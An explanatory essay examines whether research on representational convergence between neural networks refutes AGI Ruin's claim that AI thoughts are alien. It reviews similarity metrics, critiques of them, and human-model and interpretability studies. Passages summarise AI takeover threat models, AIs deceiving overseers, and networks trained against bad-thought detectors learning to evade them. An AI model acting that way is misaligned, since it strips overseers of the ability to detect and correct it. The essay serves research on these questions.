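# Does the Platonic representation hypothesis refute AGI Ruin's claim that AI thoughts are alien?

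## What Lethality 33 claims, and the objection from convergence

Lethality 33 is one of 43 numbered items in *AGI Ruin*, a well-known list of reasons why advanced artificial intelligence would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the list in June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match or beat people across the full range of tasks, not just at one. In item 33, Yudkowsky writes that an AI does not think in the concepts people use, and that its thoughts would make little sense to us even if we could read them.

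Two years later, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is right, and if people have much the same model, then AI thoughts may not be so alien. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on exactly what Yudkowsky claimed and on what a few technical terms mean.

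### Networks, representations and goals

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture or codes that stand for pieces of text, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them to another layer that does much the same. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts them at random, measures how wrong the network's answers are, nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Yudkowsky mentions in Lethality 33, got its 175 billion weights this way, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

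Partway through its calculation, a network has turned the input into a list of numbers, or vector, which is its representation of the input. An onlooker can interpret a vector only by comparing it with others. If the vectors for a wolf and a dog are close together and the vector for a teapot is far from both, the network treats wolves and dogs as alike. Two networks can use entirely different numbers and still place wolves and dogs close together and teapots far from both. Their representational similarity is the degree to which they treat the same inputs as alike. When researchers report that networks "converge", they have usually measured an increase in this similarity.

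A goal is the outcome a system steers towards when it chooses what to do. Two chess players may see the board in exactly the same way and want opposite results. In this field, "alignment" means giving an AI the goals its makers intended, so a network could have an excellent representation of the world and still be badly misaligned.

### What the item asserts

Lethality 33 ends the part of the list on interpretability, which is research that tries to read what a network computes from its internal numbers. That part begins with item 25, where Yudkowsky complains that "we've got no idea what's actually going on inside" the giant tables of numbers. Item 25 is only about opacity, and thoughts we can't read may still be ordinary ones, like those in a diary written in cipher.

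In Lethality 33 he goes further. GPT-3 is hard to understand, he writes, "not only because the matrices are opaque" but because the stuff behind them is probably alien as well. Break the cipher, and the diary still makes no sense. His wording contains three separate claims:

- (a) AI concepts differ from ours. The AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use".
- (b) They would translate badly. Behind the wall of numbers lies "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking".
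- (c) The difference is extreme. The AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

One of these three claims can be true while another is false, though much of the later argument conflates them. Someone who grew up with Fahrenheit has a slightly different concept of a hot day from someone who grew up with Celsius, but one line of arithmetic converts between the two scales. People who class whales as fish can learn what a zoologist means by "fish" from a sentence or two of explanation. So concepts can differ and still translate well, provided a faithful translation exists and is short enough. The claim about scale is the easiest of the three to refute, since a fair amount of overlap would be enough, whereas the claim that AI concepts differ from ours would hold even if only some of them did.

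There is also the matter of which AI he means. The opening sentence of the item is flat and unhedged, and it concerns "the AI", which in the context of the list is the dangerous system of the future. The following sentence concerns GPT-3, and there Yudkowsky writes "very likely". That makes part of Lethality 33 an ordinary empirical claim about a kind of machine that already exists. Researchers can open up GPT-3's relatives and look. What they find bears on the future system only by extrapolation, and someone could consistently hold that GPT-3 turned out fairly familiar inside and that its distant successors will not. (Yudkowsky himself, in a 2024 comment, expected the overlap to be best for the physical world and worst where concepts depend on the thinker's own make-up.)

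### How much of the case for doom depends on it

AGI Ruin's argument that AI is dangerous depends less on alien concepts than one might think. MIRI's copy of the list opens with the sources of the danger, and alien concepts are not among them. It starts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. It adds the technical difficulty of aiming a powerful system at the right goal, and then "instrumental convergence", the observation that very different goals all give an AI reason to gain resources and keep control of them. The stock example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI needs an ordinary concept of a paperclip, and it kills people because they are made of atoms it can use, which requires no strange ideas about people.

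Many other items would hold just as well for a mind that thought in our concepts. Item 3 is that humanity must get alignment right on the first dangerous try. In item 16 Yudkowsky argues that training hard on some target does not make the system adopt that target as its goal. His evidence is that evolution selected our ancestors very strictly for reproductive success, yet people do not explicitly pursue it. Item 31 is that a clever enough system can choose its behaviour to deceive its overseers. In item 30 he even uses a human example, remarking that nobody could fully vet the plans of an unaligned person who was as smart as they were and trying to fool them.

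Two of the interpretability items suppose that we have managed to read a system's thoughts, and neither depends on those thoughts being alien. In item 26 Yudkowsky argues that even if we knew a medium-strength system was planning to kill us, we still wouldn't know how to build a stronger system that wasn't. In item 27 he warns that training a network against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts the detector misses.

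*AGI Ruin*'s pessimism about remedies relies on Lethality 33. The clearest account of this comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Wentworth quotes the item in full and takes it as a sign that Yudkowsky rejects the "natural abstraction hypothesis". Roughly, the hypothesis is that the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will end up with them, and most human concepts will translate faithfully and fairly briefly into a strong AI's internal terms.

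Wentworth then asks what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. For simplicity, he assumes the extreme case, in which human concepts cannot be translated into the AI's at all, perhaps because a faithful translation would be too long to fit in the system. Nobody could then give the AI human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because the meaning of the instructions would not carry over. An AI that sincerely cared about keeping humans around would care about its own notion of "humans", and would replace us with something that fitted that notion and took fewer resources. Interpretability would yield rough correlations that break in new situations. Even corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction, would be out of reach unless the concept were so natural that an alien mind would have it too. Wentworth finds a 99% probability of doom "entirely reasonable" in such a world. He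 puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%, and if natural abstraction works, all of those remedies become options again.

But "back on the table" does not mean "solved". Yudkowsky replied that he also doubts whether present methods can point an AI in any chosen direction, even where a good translation exists, and he guessed that this doubt accounted for more of the disagreement. Refuting Lethality 33 would therefore reopen several possible ways to avoid the danger, but leave the argument that the danger exists mostly unchanged.

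### Early replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, posted the best-known reply to the list on 19 June 2022, accepting about half of it and disputing most of the rest. Six days earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had gone through the items one at a time in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), which is more useful for Lethality 33. He first answers "Yes" and adds that 99% of people need to understand that the AI does not think like they do. He then wavers, asking, "But maybe it kind of does?"

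He had two reasons. The first came from conversations with interpretability researchers, including Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. Mowshowitz reports that, to the extent they had managed to look inside a network, it was surprisingly readable, and many of the individual neurons "meant something". This evidence is secondhand, and he treats it as such, but it bears directly on the claim about translation. The second reason came from item 22 of the same list, where Yudkowsky argues that general intelligence has a relatively simple core structure. He says this is why general intelligence exists at all, and why humans can walk on the Moon although they didn't evolve to do anything like it. Mowshowitz suggests that if humans and AIs both run on that core, they might be less different than Yudkowsky claims in Lethality 33.

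That is a convergence argument made two years before the Platonic representation hypothesis, although it concerns how minds reason and not which concepts they use. Two minds could reason the same way and still divide up the world differently. Mowshowitz doubted item 22 itself. He still expected an AI to be a lot more alien than, say, the ancient Egyptians, and questioned only whether it would be alien on a "staggering scale".

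A commenter under the original post argued similarly from item 22 that "agents" and "values" are themselves natural concepts, so an AI could learn to find another agent and work out what it wants. The commenter was disputing item 24, in which Yudkowsky argues that human values are too complicated to get right on the first try. Another commenter objected that people are not very coherent, which makes it much harder to say what a human brain as a whole wants than what a tidy optimizer wants. The exchange is about whether human values are something one could find, and it bears only indirectly on Lethality 33.

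In April 2026, about four years after the list appeared on LessWrong, a contributor to the forum re-graded it against the models of the day. The re-grader grants, in answer to item 25, that people now have "a little bit more idea" of what goes on inside networks. The re-grader also disputes a number of other items at length, but offers no argument either way about whether AI concepts are alien.

A commenter there cited a relevant forecast. In September 2022, a market on the prediction site Manifold let people bet on whether, by the end of 2026, anyone would be able to see into some useful internal pattern of a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had bet the probability down to 25%. That number fits the view that the patterns are alien and will stay unreadable, but, as the commenter noticed, it would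 fit equally well if the patterns were all simple and familiar.

### The convergence objection

The Platonic representation hypothesis gave the doubters something firmer to work with, because Huh and his colleagues had compared actual networks, including networks for images with networks for text. Spelled out, the convergence objection goes like this:

1. Neural networks trained separately, on different data and tasks, converge on similar representations.
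2. What they converge on is the structure of the world that produced the data.
3. Human minds, which learned from the same world, track the same structure.
4. So the concepts of an AI resemble ours.
5. So Lethality 33 is false.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement. Premise 2 is an interpretation of that measurement, since networks might also agree because their makers fed them overlapping data or built them to similar designs. Yudkowsky is sympathetic to the idea behind premise 2. In item 21 he grants that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is like, and that training pushes a system towards it. Premise 3 is about people, so comparing networks with one another can't establish it. A hundred networks could agree with one another but not with any human. How closely AI concepts must "resemble" ours in line 4 depends on which claim the objector is disputing. A modest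 resemblance would be enough against the claim that AI is alien on a staggering scale. The claim about translation is harder to rebut, because the objector needs a short translation from the AI's concepts to ours that keeps the parts we care about.

Some readers also conclude that, since AIs see the world as we do, they will want what we want. Nothing in lines 1 to 5 supports this further inference. As the chess players show, two agents can see a situation the same way and want different outcomes.

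John David Pressman, who writes about AI, has given one of the fullest versions of the argument from convergence. He observes that different models above a certain size learn similar features across training runs, tasks and kinds of data, and that researchers can now translate between the internal vectors of different models without matched examples. He argues that networks form much the same representation of the world and differ only in their last layers, which turn that representation into an answer for their particular task. He says this is why retraining only the last layer of older image networks worked so well.

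Pressman's second line of evidence concerns people as well as networks. Critics who call networks alien often point to adversarial examples. If faint, specially computed noise is added to a photograph of an apple, a network may classify it as a dog, a mistake no human would make. Pressman cites work by Aleksander Madry and colleagues and by Stanislav Fort and colleagues, who trained or assembled networks that partly resist such attacks. The changes needed to fool these networks are meaningful to people. To make one misread a handwritten digit, an attacker has to make the digit look like a different one to humans too. This is some support for premise 3, which similarity between networks could not provide. But it comes from image recognition, and a shared sense of what a 7 looks like is weak evidence of shared concepts of honesty or harm.

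Pressman's named target is an older thesis of Yudkowsky's, that the space of possible minds is so vast that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. The evidence against this thesis is weaker than it may seem, because a thesis about which minds are possible can be true even if every network anyone trains ends up in the same small part of that space. Pressman partly concedes this. He is no longer sure the thesis holds in theory, but he firmly claims only that it is "clearly not very true in practice", and he grants that a vast space of possible goals would remain. In Lethality 33, Yudkowsky makes a claim about what is inside GPT-3, a network that somebody actually trained, so Pressman's evidence counts more directly against Lethality 33 than against the thesis he set out to attack.

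## How strong is the evidence that AI models converge?

The convergence objection rests on the premise that separately trained networks come to represent things in similar ways. The usual source is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which reports a highest similarity score of 0.16 between a vision model and a language model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether 0.16 is high or low depends on how the score works, which several groups examined in detail in 2026.

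### How to compare two networks

Two networks' vectors may differ in length as well as in their numbers, so Huh and colleagues first compare each network's vectors with one another. If f(x) is the vector a network produces for input x, the kernel is

K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For vectors of equal length, the result is largest when they point the same way. A table of K for every pair of inputs therefore records which inputs the network treats as alike. Two networks that have processed the same thousand inputs give two tables of the same size, however long their vectors are. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers give one the pictures and the other the captions. Row 5, column 9 then concerns pictures 5 and 9 in one table and captions 5 and 9 in the other.

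The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares the two tables. An item's score is the fraction of its k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. For example, if k = 2 and a photograph of a wolf has nearest neighbours {a, b} in one network and {a, c} in the other, the networks share one neighbour out of two, so the wolf scores 1/2. If a teapot has the same neighbours in both networks, it scores 1, and the average over the two items is 3/4.

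The score doesn't depend on how close the shared neighbours are. Item a counts as a shared neighbour even if one network puts it right beside the wolf and the other puts it barely closer than the items that aren't neighbours. Two unrelated networks also score slightly above zero, because with n items they share, on average, k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs, so the chance score is about 0.01.

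A score of 0.16 means that, out of ten neighbours, the two models have on average 1.6 in common, far more than the 0.1 expected by chance but far fewer than the ten that full agreement would give. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or "poor alignment with major differences left to explain".

### The two main experiments

In one experiment, Huh and colleagues ran 78 vision models with different designs, training goals and training images on Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes. They also tested each model on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a varied set of other visual tasks, and sorted the models into bins by their average result. Representational similarity was high within the bins of strong models and lower within the bins of weak ones.

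The better-known experiment compared language models with vision models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, scored higher than the rest, as expected, but lost some of that advantage after further training on image classification alone. In a smaller test, more detailed captions also raised the score.

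Both results are correlations across existing models, and they don't establish that the trend has an endpoint. Huh and colleagues published the work as a position paper, a format for arguing a view.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence, and present each as a hypothesis. First, a network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on the shape of the ears, but each further task rules out some representations, and few work for all of them. Second, if there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to be able to express it than two small ones. Large networks could still fit the same data in different and needlessly complicated ways, but the third hypothesis is that training tends to settle on simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

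They also offer a piece of mathematics to support the second premise of the objection, that what networks converge on is the structure of the world. Imagine a world made up of separate events, and a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network has the kernel

K(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant.

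The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. It is 0 for unrelated things and about 1.4 for things that occur together four times as often as they would by chance. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and that either one identifies the event. Pictures then co-occur exactly as often as their captions do, so the ideal vision network and the ideal language network have the same kernel, apart from the constant.

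Huh and colleagues concede that real captions don't uniquely identify events, and ask whether language can describe the experience of a total solar eclipse, or a picture convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the information that two kinds of input share to limit how similar their representations can become. They also concede that robotics had not shown the same convergence, and that networks may be alike because their designers make similar choices. AI researchers often set out to imitate people, and they favour designs that suit the available chips. The argument covers only systems trained to do many things well. A specialised program, such as one that predicts protein structures, may do best with shortcuts that are useless for other tasks, such as keeping a car in its lane.

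### Does network size create the similarity?

Larger models are better models, so anything that raises the similarity scores of large networks will look like convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two such effects. The first affects measures that compare two whole kernels at once, the most popular of which is CKA (centred kernel alignment). When the vectors have many entries and the sample is small, even unrelated random vectors get a CKA well above zero. The second effect comes from the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers that could match well by chance, and deeper networks have more.

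Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one, and repeating the entire procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this a few hundred times to see how high the score gets by chance. They then take the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with τ at 0.25 would become 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

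Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the measure behind the best-known result of 2024, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This is expected, because the chance level of that score, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on how long the vectors are. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, and say that this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

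However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction has a weakness. Its threshold, τ, depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the real match is. If the chance level in those layers rises faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can remove the trend or even reverse it. It changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia, where the real score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tried. They conclude that convergence of the whole geometry "remains open".

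Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before they compare vectors. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for one model family, BLOOMZ, at the middle layer, the trend in the nearest-neighbour score changed from 0.84 to −0.92, meaning that larger models agreed less with vision models. This is only one small family at one depth, but a law of nature ought not to depend so heavily on a data-cleaning step.

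### Neighbours agree better than distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global structure mixes up two questions, because their local measure captured only *which* items are related, while their global measures also captured *how far apart* they are. The paper introduces a global measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the network that joins all the items with the smallest possible total length. The measure counts the links that two models' trees share, regardless of the links' lengths. This overlap rose with model size much as the nearest-neighbour score did, even after correction.

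Next they gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour when the two models disagreed about its length. When a 10% mismatch removed about three-fifths of the credit, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original level. They fell to under 6% when a 1% mismatch removed that much. The last figure is weak evidence, because hardly any two measuring systems would pass such a strict test. The improvement with model size also flattened out as the test became stricter, which is more telling.

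On the global result, Shi and colleagues point out that any minimum spanning tree must contain the link from each item to its single nearest neighbour. These made up about 88% of the links that the two models' trees shared. The remaining long-range links agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but this agreement was not shown to increase with model size. The spanning tree therefore adds rather little to the nearest-neighbour result.

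Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that networks agree about neighbours but not about distances because a representation is roughly a sum of a few attributes. Wolves and dogs, for example, are both furry, four-legged and toothed. If one network gives more weight to fur and another to teeth, the distance from wolf to dog will differ between them, but in both the wolf will be nearer to the dog than to a teapot, because it shares more attributes with the dog. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The rewritten vectors usually agreed better between vision and language than the originals did.

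They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error is, so a word four times as common has about half the error. This favors the hypothesis because it means some of the present disagreement comes from a shortage of data.

### What happens with millions of examples

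The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%. A sample that small may contain only a handful of cars, so two models can pick the same neighbours for a photograph of a car simply because they have few alternatives. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original pictures but let the models pick neighbours from far larger collections. With plenty of cars available, two models may reasonably pick different neighbours. A vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make.

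For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Scores between two vision models or two language models fell much less. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the collection, the score between vision and language models stayed steady. At one million pairs, the score was still linked to language ability when it used the nearest 1%, but not when it used the nearest ten.

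Shi and colleagues don't dispute the fall, but they attribute at least part of it to the change of scale. Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million depends on much finer detail than matching ten out of 1,024, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. In their own tests, each time the collection doubled, vision-language pairs typically lost about a third of their score and pairs of vision models about 14%. Copies of a single language model, trained from different random starting points, lost almost nothing. The change of scale alone should have lowered all three scores alike, so vision and language models do arrange fine detail differently.

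Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision-language pairs then reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure dominated by broad differences, and 51–58% on a measure that grades the full ordering of distances.

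The 2024 paper's forecast has also had mixed success. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer, on the original 1,024 pairs. Among the newer models, agreement with vision models partly continued to rise with capability when capability was measured by how well they predict ordinary text, but it levelled off when capability was measured by questions on science, general knowledge, mathematics and logic. The study covered only models whose internal numbers outsiders can inspect, which excludes the strongest commercial systems.

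### The world, or a common design?

The second premise can be challenged even where networks agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from observed convergence. Shared data is another possible explanation. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree about broad categories.

The similarity might also come from the models' design. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, with untrained networks with random weights as a control. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Some of this is probably the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, since Usama and Chang used raw CKA on a small sample. Still, a high CKA between two language models is not, on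 its own, evidence that they have learned the same thing. The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems most got right, except in mathematics. We would expect the opposite if accuracy about the world made models converge.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test, because its networks had to predict how a scene changes after an action. The scenes came from five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or moving a rope. Every predictor had the same design, but each got its view of the scene from a different ready-made vision model, which stayed fixed. Over ten rounds of training, most predictors moved towards a common arrangement of neighbours, and they did not simply copy this agreement from the vision models. Li and colleagues could also join the first half of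 one predictor to the second half of another with a small trained adapter. These hybrids succeeded in 72–90% of attempts in the maze and 0–64% in a harder task with a wall.

The predictor that relied on ResNet, an older type of vision model with a different internal design, never converged with the others. In the maze, it had the lowest similarity even though it planned about as well as some of the predictors that did converge, so the expectation that weak models will differ does not explain that result. The same world and the same goal were not enough to overcome a difference in design, at least within the training that Li and colleagues gave it.

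The best support for the second premise comes from scientific models, such as those trained on molecules. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some use chemical formulas written as text, and others use the positions of atoms in space. Their representations were significantly similar, and more so among models that performed better. This suggests that specialised systems may converge more than Huh and colleagues feared, at least when they model the same kind of physical matter. The question is not settled, however, because Shi and colleagues note that Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh looked at single atoms instead of whole structures and found almost no overlap between the nearest neighbours in some of the same models' representations.

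### What converges, and how far

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reasonably objects that nobody can call the Platonic representation hypothesis true or false without first deciding which differences between representations to ignore. If any linear re-mapping of the vectors counts as a match, nearly everything matches on a small enough sample, but hardly any two networks match if distances have to agree exactly.

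The first premise of the convergence objection holds up well for broad categories. Vision and language models trained without each other's data both represent wolves as more similar to dogs than to teapots, and among models tested up to 2024, the more capable ones agreed on such groupings more consistently. On finer distinctions, models of the same kind still agree fairly well, but vision and language models mostly don't agree with each other. The second premise is plausible for the physical world, but experiments so far can't separate the world's influence from that of common data and common designs. An objector can therefore cite shared broad categories against Lethality 33, but the evidence doesn't yet support a shared detailed representation of the world.

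## Does convergence make AI thoughts human and readable?

For the convergence objection to work, networks have to agree with people as well as with one another. To answer the claim that AI thoughts would translate badly, people also have to be able to follow what the networks do, and agreement alone doesn't make that possible. For example, people and dogs can both smell the difference between coffee and petrol, but we can't follow what a dog is doing when it tracks someone across a field.

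### From other networks to people

Some writers quickly extend convergence from AI models to people. Gyges, in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argues that there is one world and so one true map of it, and that since we live in the same world, "we each hold pieces of it". Gyges considers a rival explanation, that networks agree because they are all built alike and all learn from us, but finds it unlikely because image models that never saw a label still line up with text models, and chance alone should produce no correlation.

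But ruling out zero agreement doesn't establish that there is only one correct map. Human influence also doesn't have to come through labels. People choose what to photograph, and, as Gyges observes, they have already distilled the interesting parts of the world into their writing. A network that learns from such data would resemble us to some extent even if the world favoured no particular concepts. This hardly weakens the objection for today's networks, because the resemblance counts even if it comes from human data. It matters more for a future system that learns mainly from its own experiments, because that system would have much less human data to learn from.

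Representational similarity also doesn't measure how a system gets from an input to an answer. One child may work out 7 × 8 by adding sevens while another has memorised the times table. If both rank a set of multiplication problems by the size of their answers, they will produce the same order.

Several groups have compared models with people directly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a large study by Du and colleagues in which people and two models (ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0) picked the odd one out among everyday objects. The researchers reduced 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects to 66 dimensions for each group. The models' dimensions were easy to name, for example "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' arrangement of the objects closely matched the human one and also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces and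 places. At least for everyday objects, this is very hard to reconcile with a mind that is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

The match is weaker for language that depends on social knowledge. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 came closest to human judgments. For sarcasm and Gen Z slang, correlations between models and people reached 0.55–0.75 in the second study, but people still agreed more with one another than with the models.

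Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, looked at which aspects of meaning match between language models and people. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten scales, such as how much a word has to do with space, movement, living things or emotion. Separately, a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of a speaker's brain as the speaker told eight stories, and 22 listeners heard recordings of the stories in the same kind of scanner. Hong and colleagues then used the ratings to predict how closely the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's.

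The models' ratings predicted this about as well as the human ratings did, and both did better than random ones. But the models' ratings and the human ratings did so in different ways, with the largest differences in animacy, emotion and socialness. Larger models were closer to people overall, but size made no clear difference on emotion. The models gave their ratings in answer to written questions, so the study compares what they report about words, not their internal numbers. The ratings could match even if the thoughts behind them differ, just as someone who has only read about grief might rate the word "funeral" as a mourner would.

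Most brain studies do use the internal numbers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. In 22, researchers gave people and a model the same material, fitted a formula to predict the brain's response from the model's vector, and scored the predictions. Larger and more capable models tended to score higher, and the review presents this as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis.

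However, a model can score well by this method without sharing human concepts, just as ice-cream sales predict the temperature fairly well although the till that records them has no concept of temperature. A longer vector also gives the formula more numbers to use. When Lin and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

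*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The networks were given recordings of six people watching three hours of *The Big Bang Theory*. Those that captured the signal best also agreed most with EEG networks of other designs. They didn't consistently have a higher mutual nearest-neighbour score with vision or language models that processed the same scenes, but they did agree more with language models on CKA, which compares the whole arrangement. Six viewers and one sitcom are a small sample, but the result shows that networks trained on human brain activity can converge with each other without clearly converging on what other kinds of network have learned.

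### Translating one network into another

Pressman cites translation between models as evidence of convergence, and the experiment behind this is more impressive than a similarity score. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector so that a search engine can find others on the same subject. They gave two such models a million passages each, with none in common, and trained a translator network to turn one model's vectors into the other's. This is like trying to learn to translate between two unknown languages from two piles of books, with no dictionary and no book in both piles.

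The translator was trained to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the target model's real ones. A vector translated there and back also had to end up where it started, and passages that were similar before translation had to be about equally similar afterwards. When Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement, accuracy for the pair of models they tested fell from 91% to zero.

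They measured accuracy by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other model came from the same passage. On text like the training data, accuracy was 82–100%, even between models built on different base networks. Models that shared the base network BERT nearly always matched without any translation, as one would expect if common design explains much of the agreement. On medical records, accuracy between different base networks fell to 1–60%. With CLIP, which learns from pictures as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72%.

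Jha and colleagues also recovered some English text. They translated the vectors of 50 Enron emails into another model's vectors and used an existing method to decode the results. For the best pairs of models, the decoded text revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails. One that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as "The upcoming expense statement" with a garbled date.

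So people can sometimes read the numbers from a model they have never had access to, which counts against the strongest form of the claim about translation. But here they recovered text that a person had typed, because a text embedding is a compressed copy of its input. GPT-3 also has to compute what to write next, and recovering the input doesn't explain how it does that.

### Reading what happens inside

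*The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that whoever has the computer can see every simulated neuron and every connection between them. Working out what they mean is difficult. A common tool is the linear probe, a formula that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. If it predicts well on new examples, the vector contains information about that label.

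Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted probes to 60 language models to test whether they represent how hard people find mathematics and programming problems. On American mathematics competition problems, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings was about 0.88, and larger models did better. When the researchers pushed the models' vectors towards the "easier" end of the scale, the models made fewer things up and gave more accurate answers, so the models were using this information.

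People can name that concept and use it to change what a model does. But a probe detects only what researchers look for. It can predict one label correctly without showing what most of the vector is for, so we can't tell from results like this how much of a model's calculation is familiar.

Chess is a good place to look for the unfamiliar part, because players have names for so much of what matters in it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a grandmaster-level network for ideas such as control of the centre and the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't easily chase a knight away. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but only 50–65% accurate in the deeper layers, which drive the network's strong play. Random guessing would get 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question.

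Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". But a network about to choose a move may simply be dropping information it no longer needs, so failing to find a human concept doesn't show that the network is using an alien one.

Work on AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, comes closer to finding foreign concepts. Researchers extracted chess concepts from it that grandmasters did not know, and the grandmasters could partly learn them. This suggests that an AI's concepts can differ from ours and still be learnable by people, at least in part. Such learning may be easier in chess than elsewhere, because the teacher can show the student many positions on a board that both understand completely.

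Adversarial examples, like the apple that a network misclassifies as a dog, suggest a more troubling kind of strangeness, which a similarity score calculated on ordinary photographs would not detect. Pressman adds to his point about attack-resistant networks that when researchers use the technique behind the attacks to search for an image that fits a description, one of the defences makes the search produce recognisable pictures instead of noise. He argues that image generators give further evidence, because changing the words of a request changes the picture to match.

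This is good evidence that networks can have humanlike concepts, but weaker evidence that they have them by default, since the resistant networks needed special training or assembly.

### What Yudkowsky expects now

In June 2024, Yudkowsky gave a more detailed forecast in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expected an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours when they serve only to predict the natural world, and wrote that he would not be surprised to find "distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expected less overlap for concepts tied to what one can do with things, and the least for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up.

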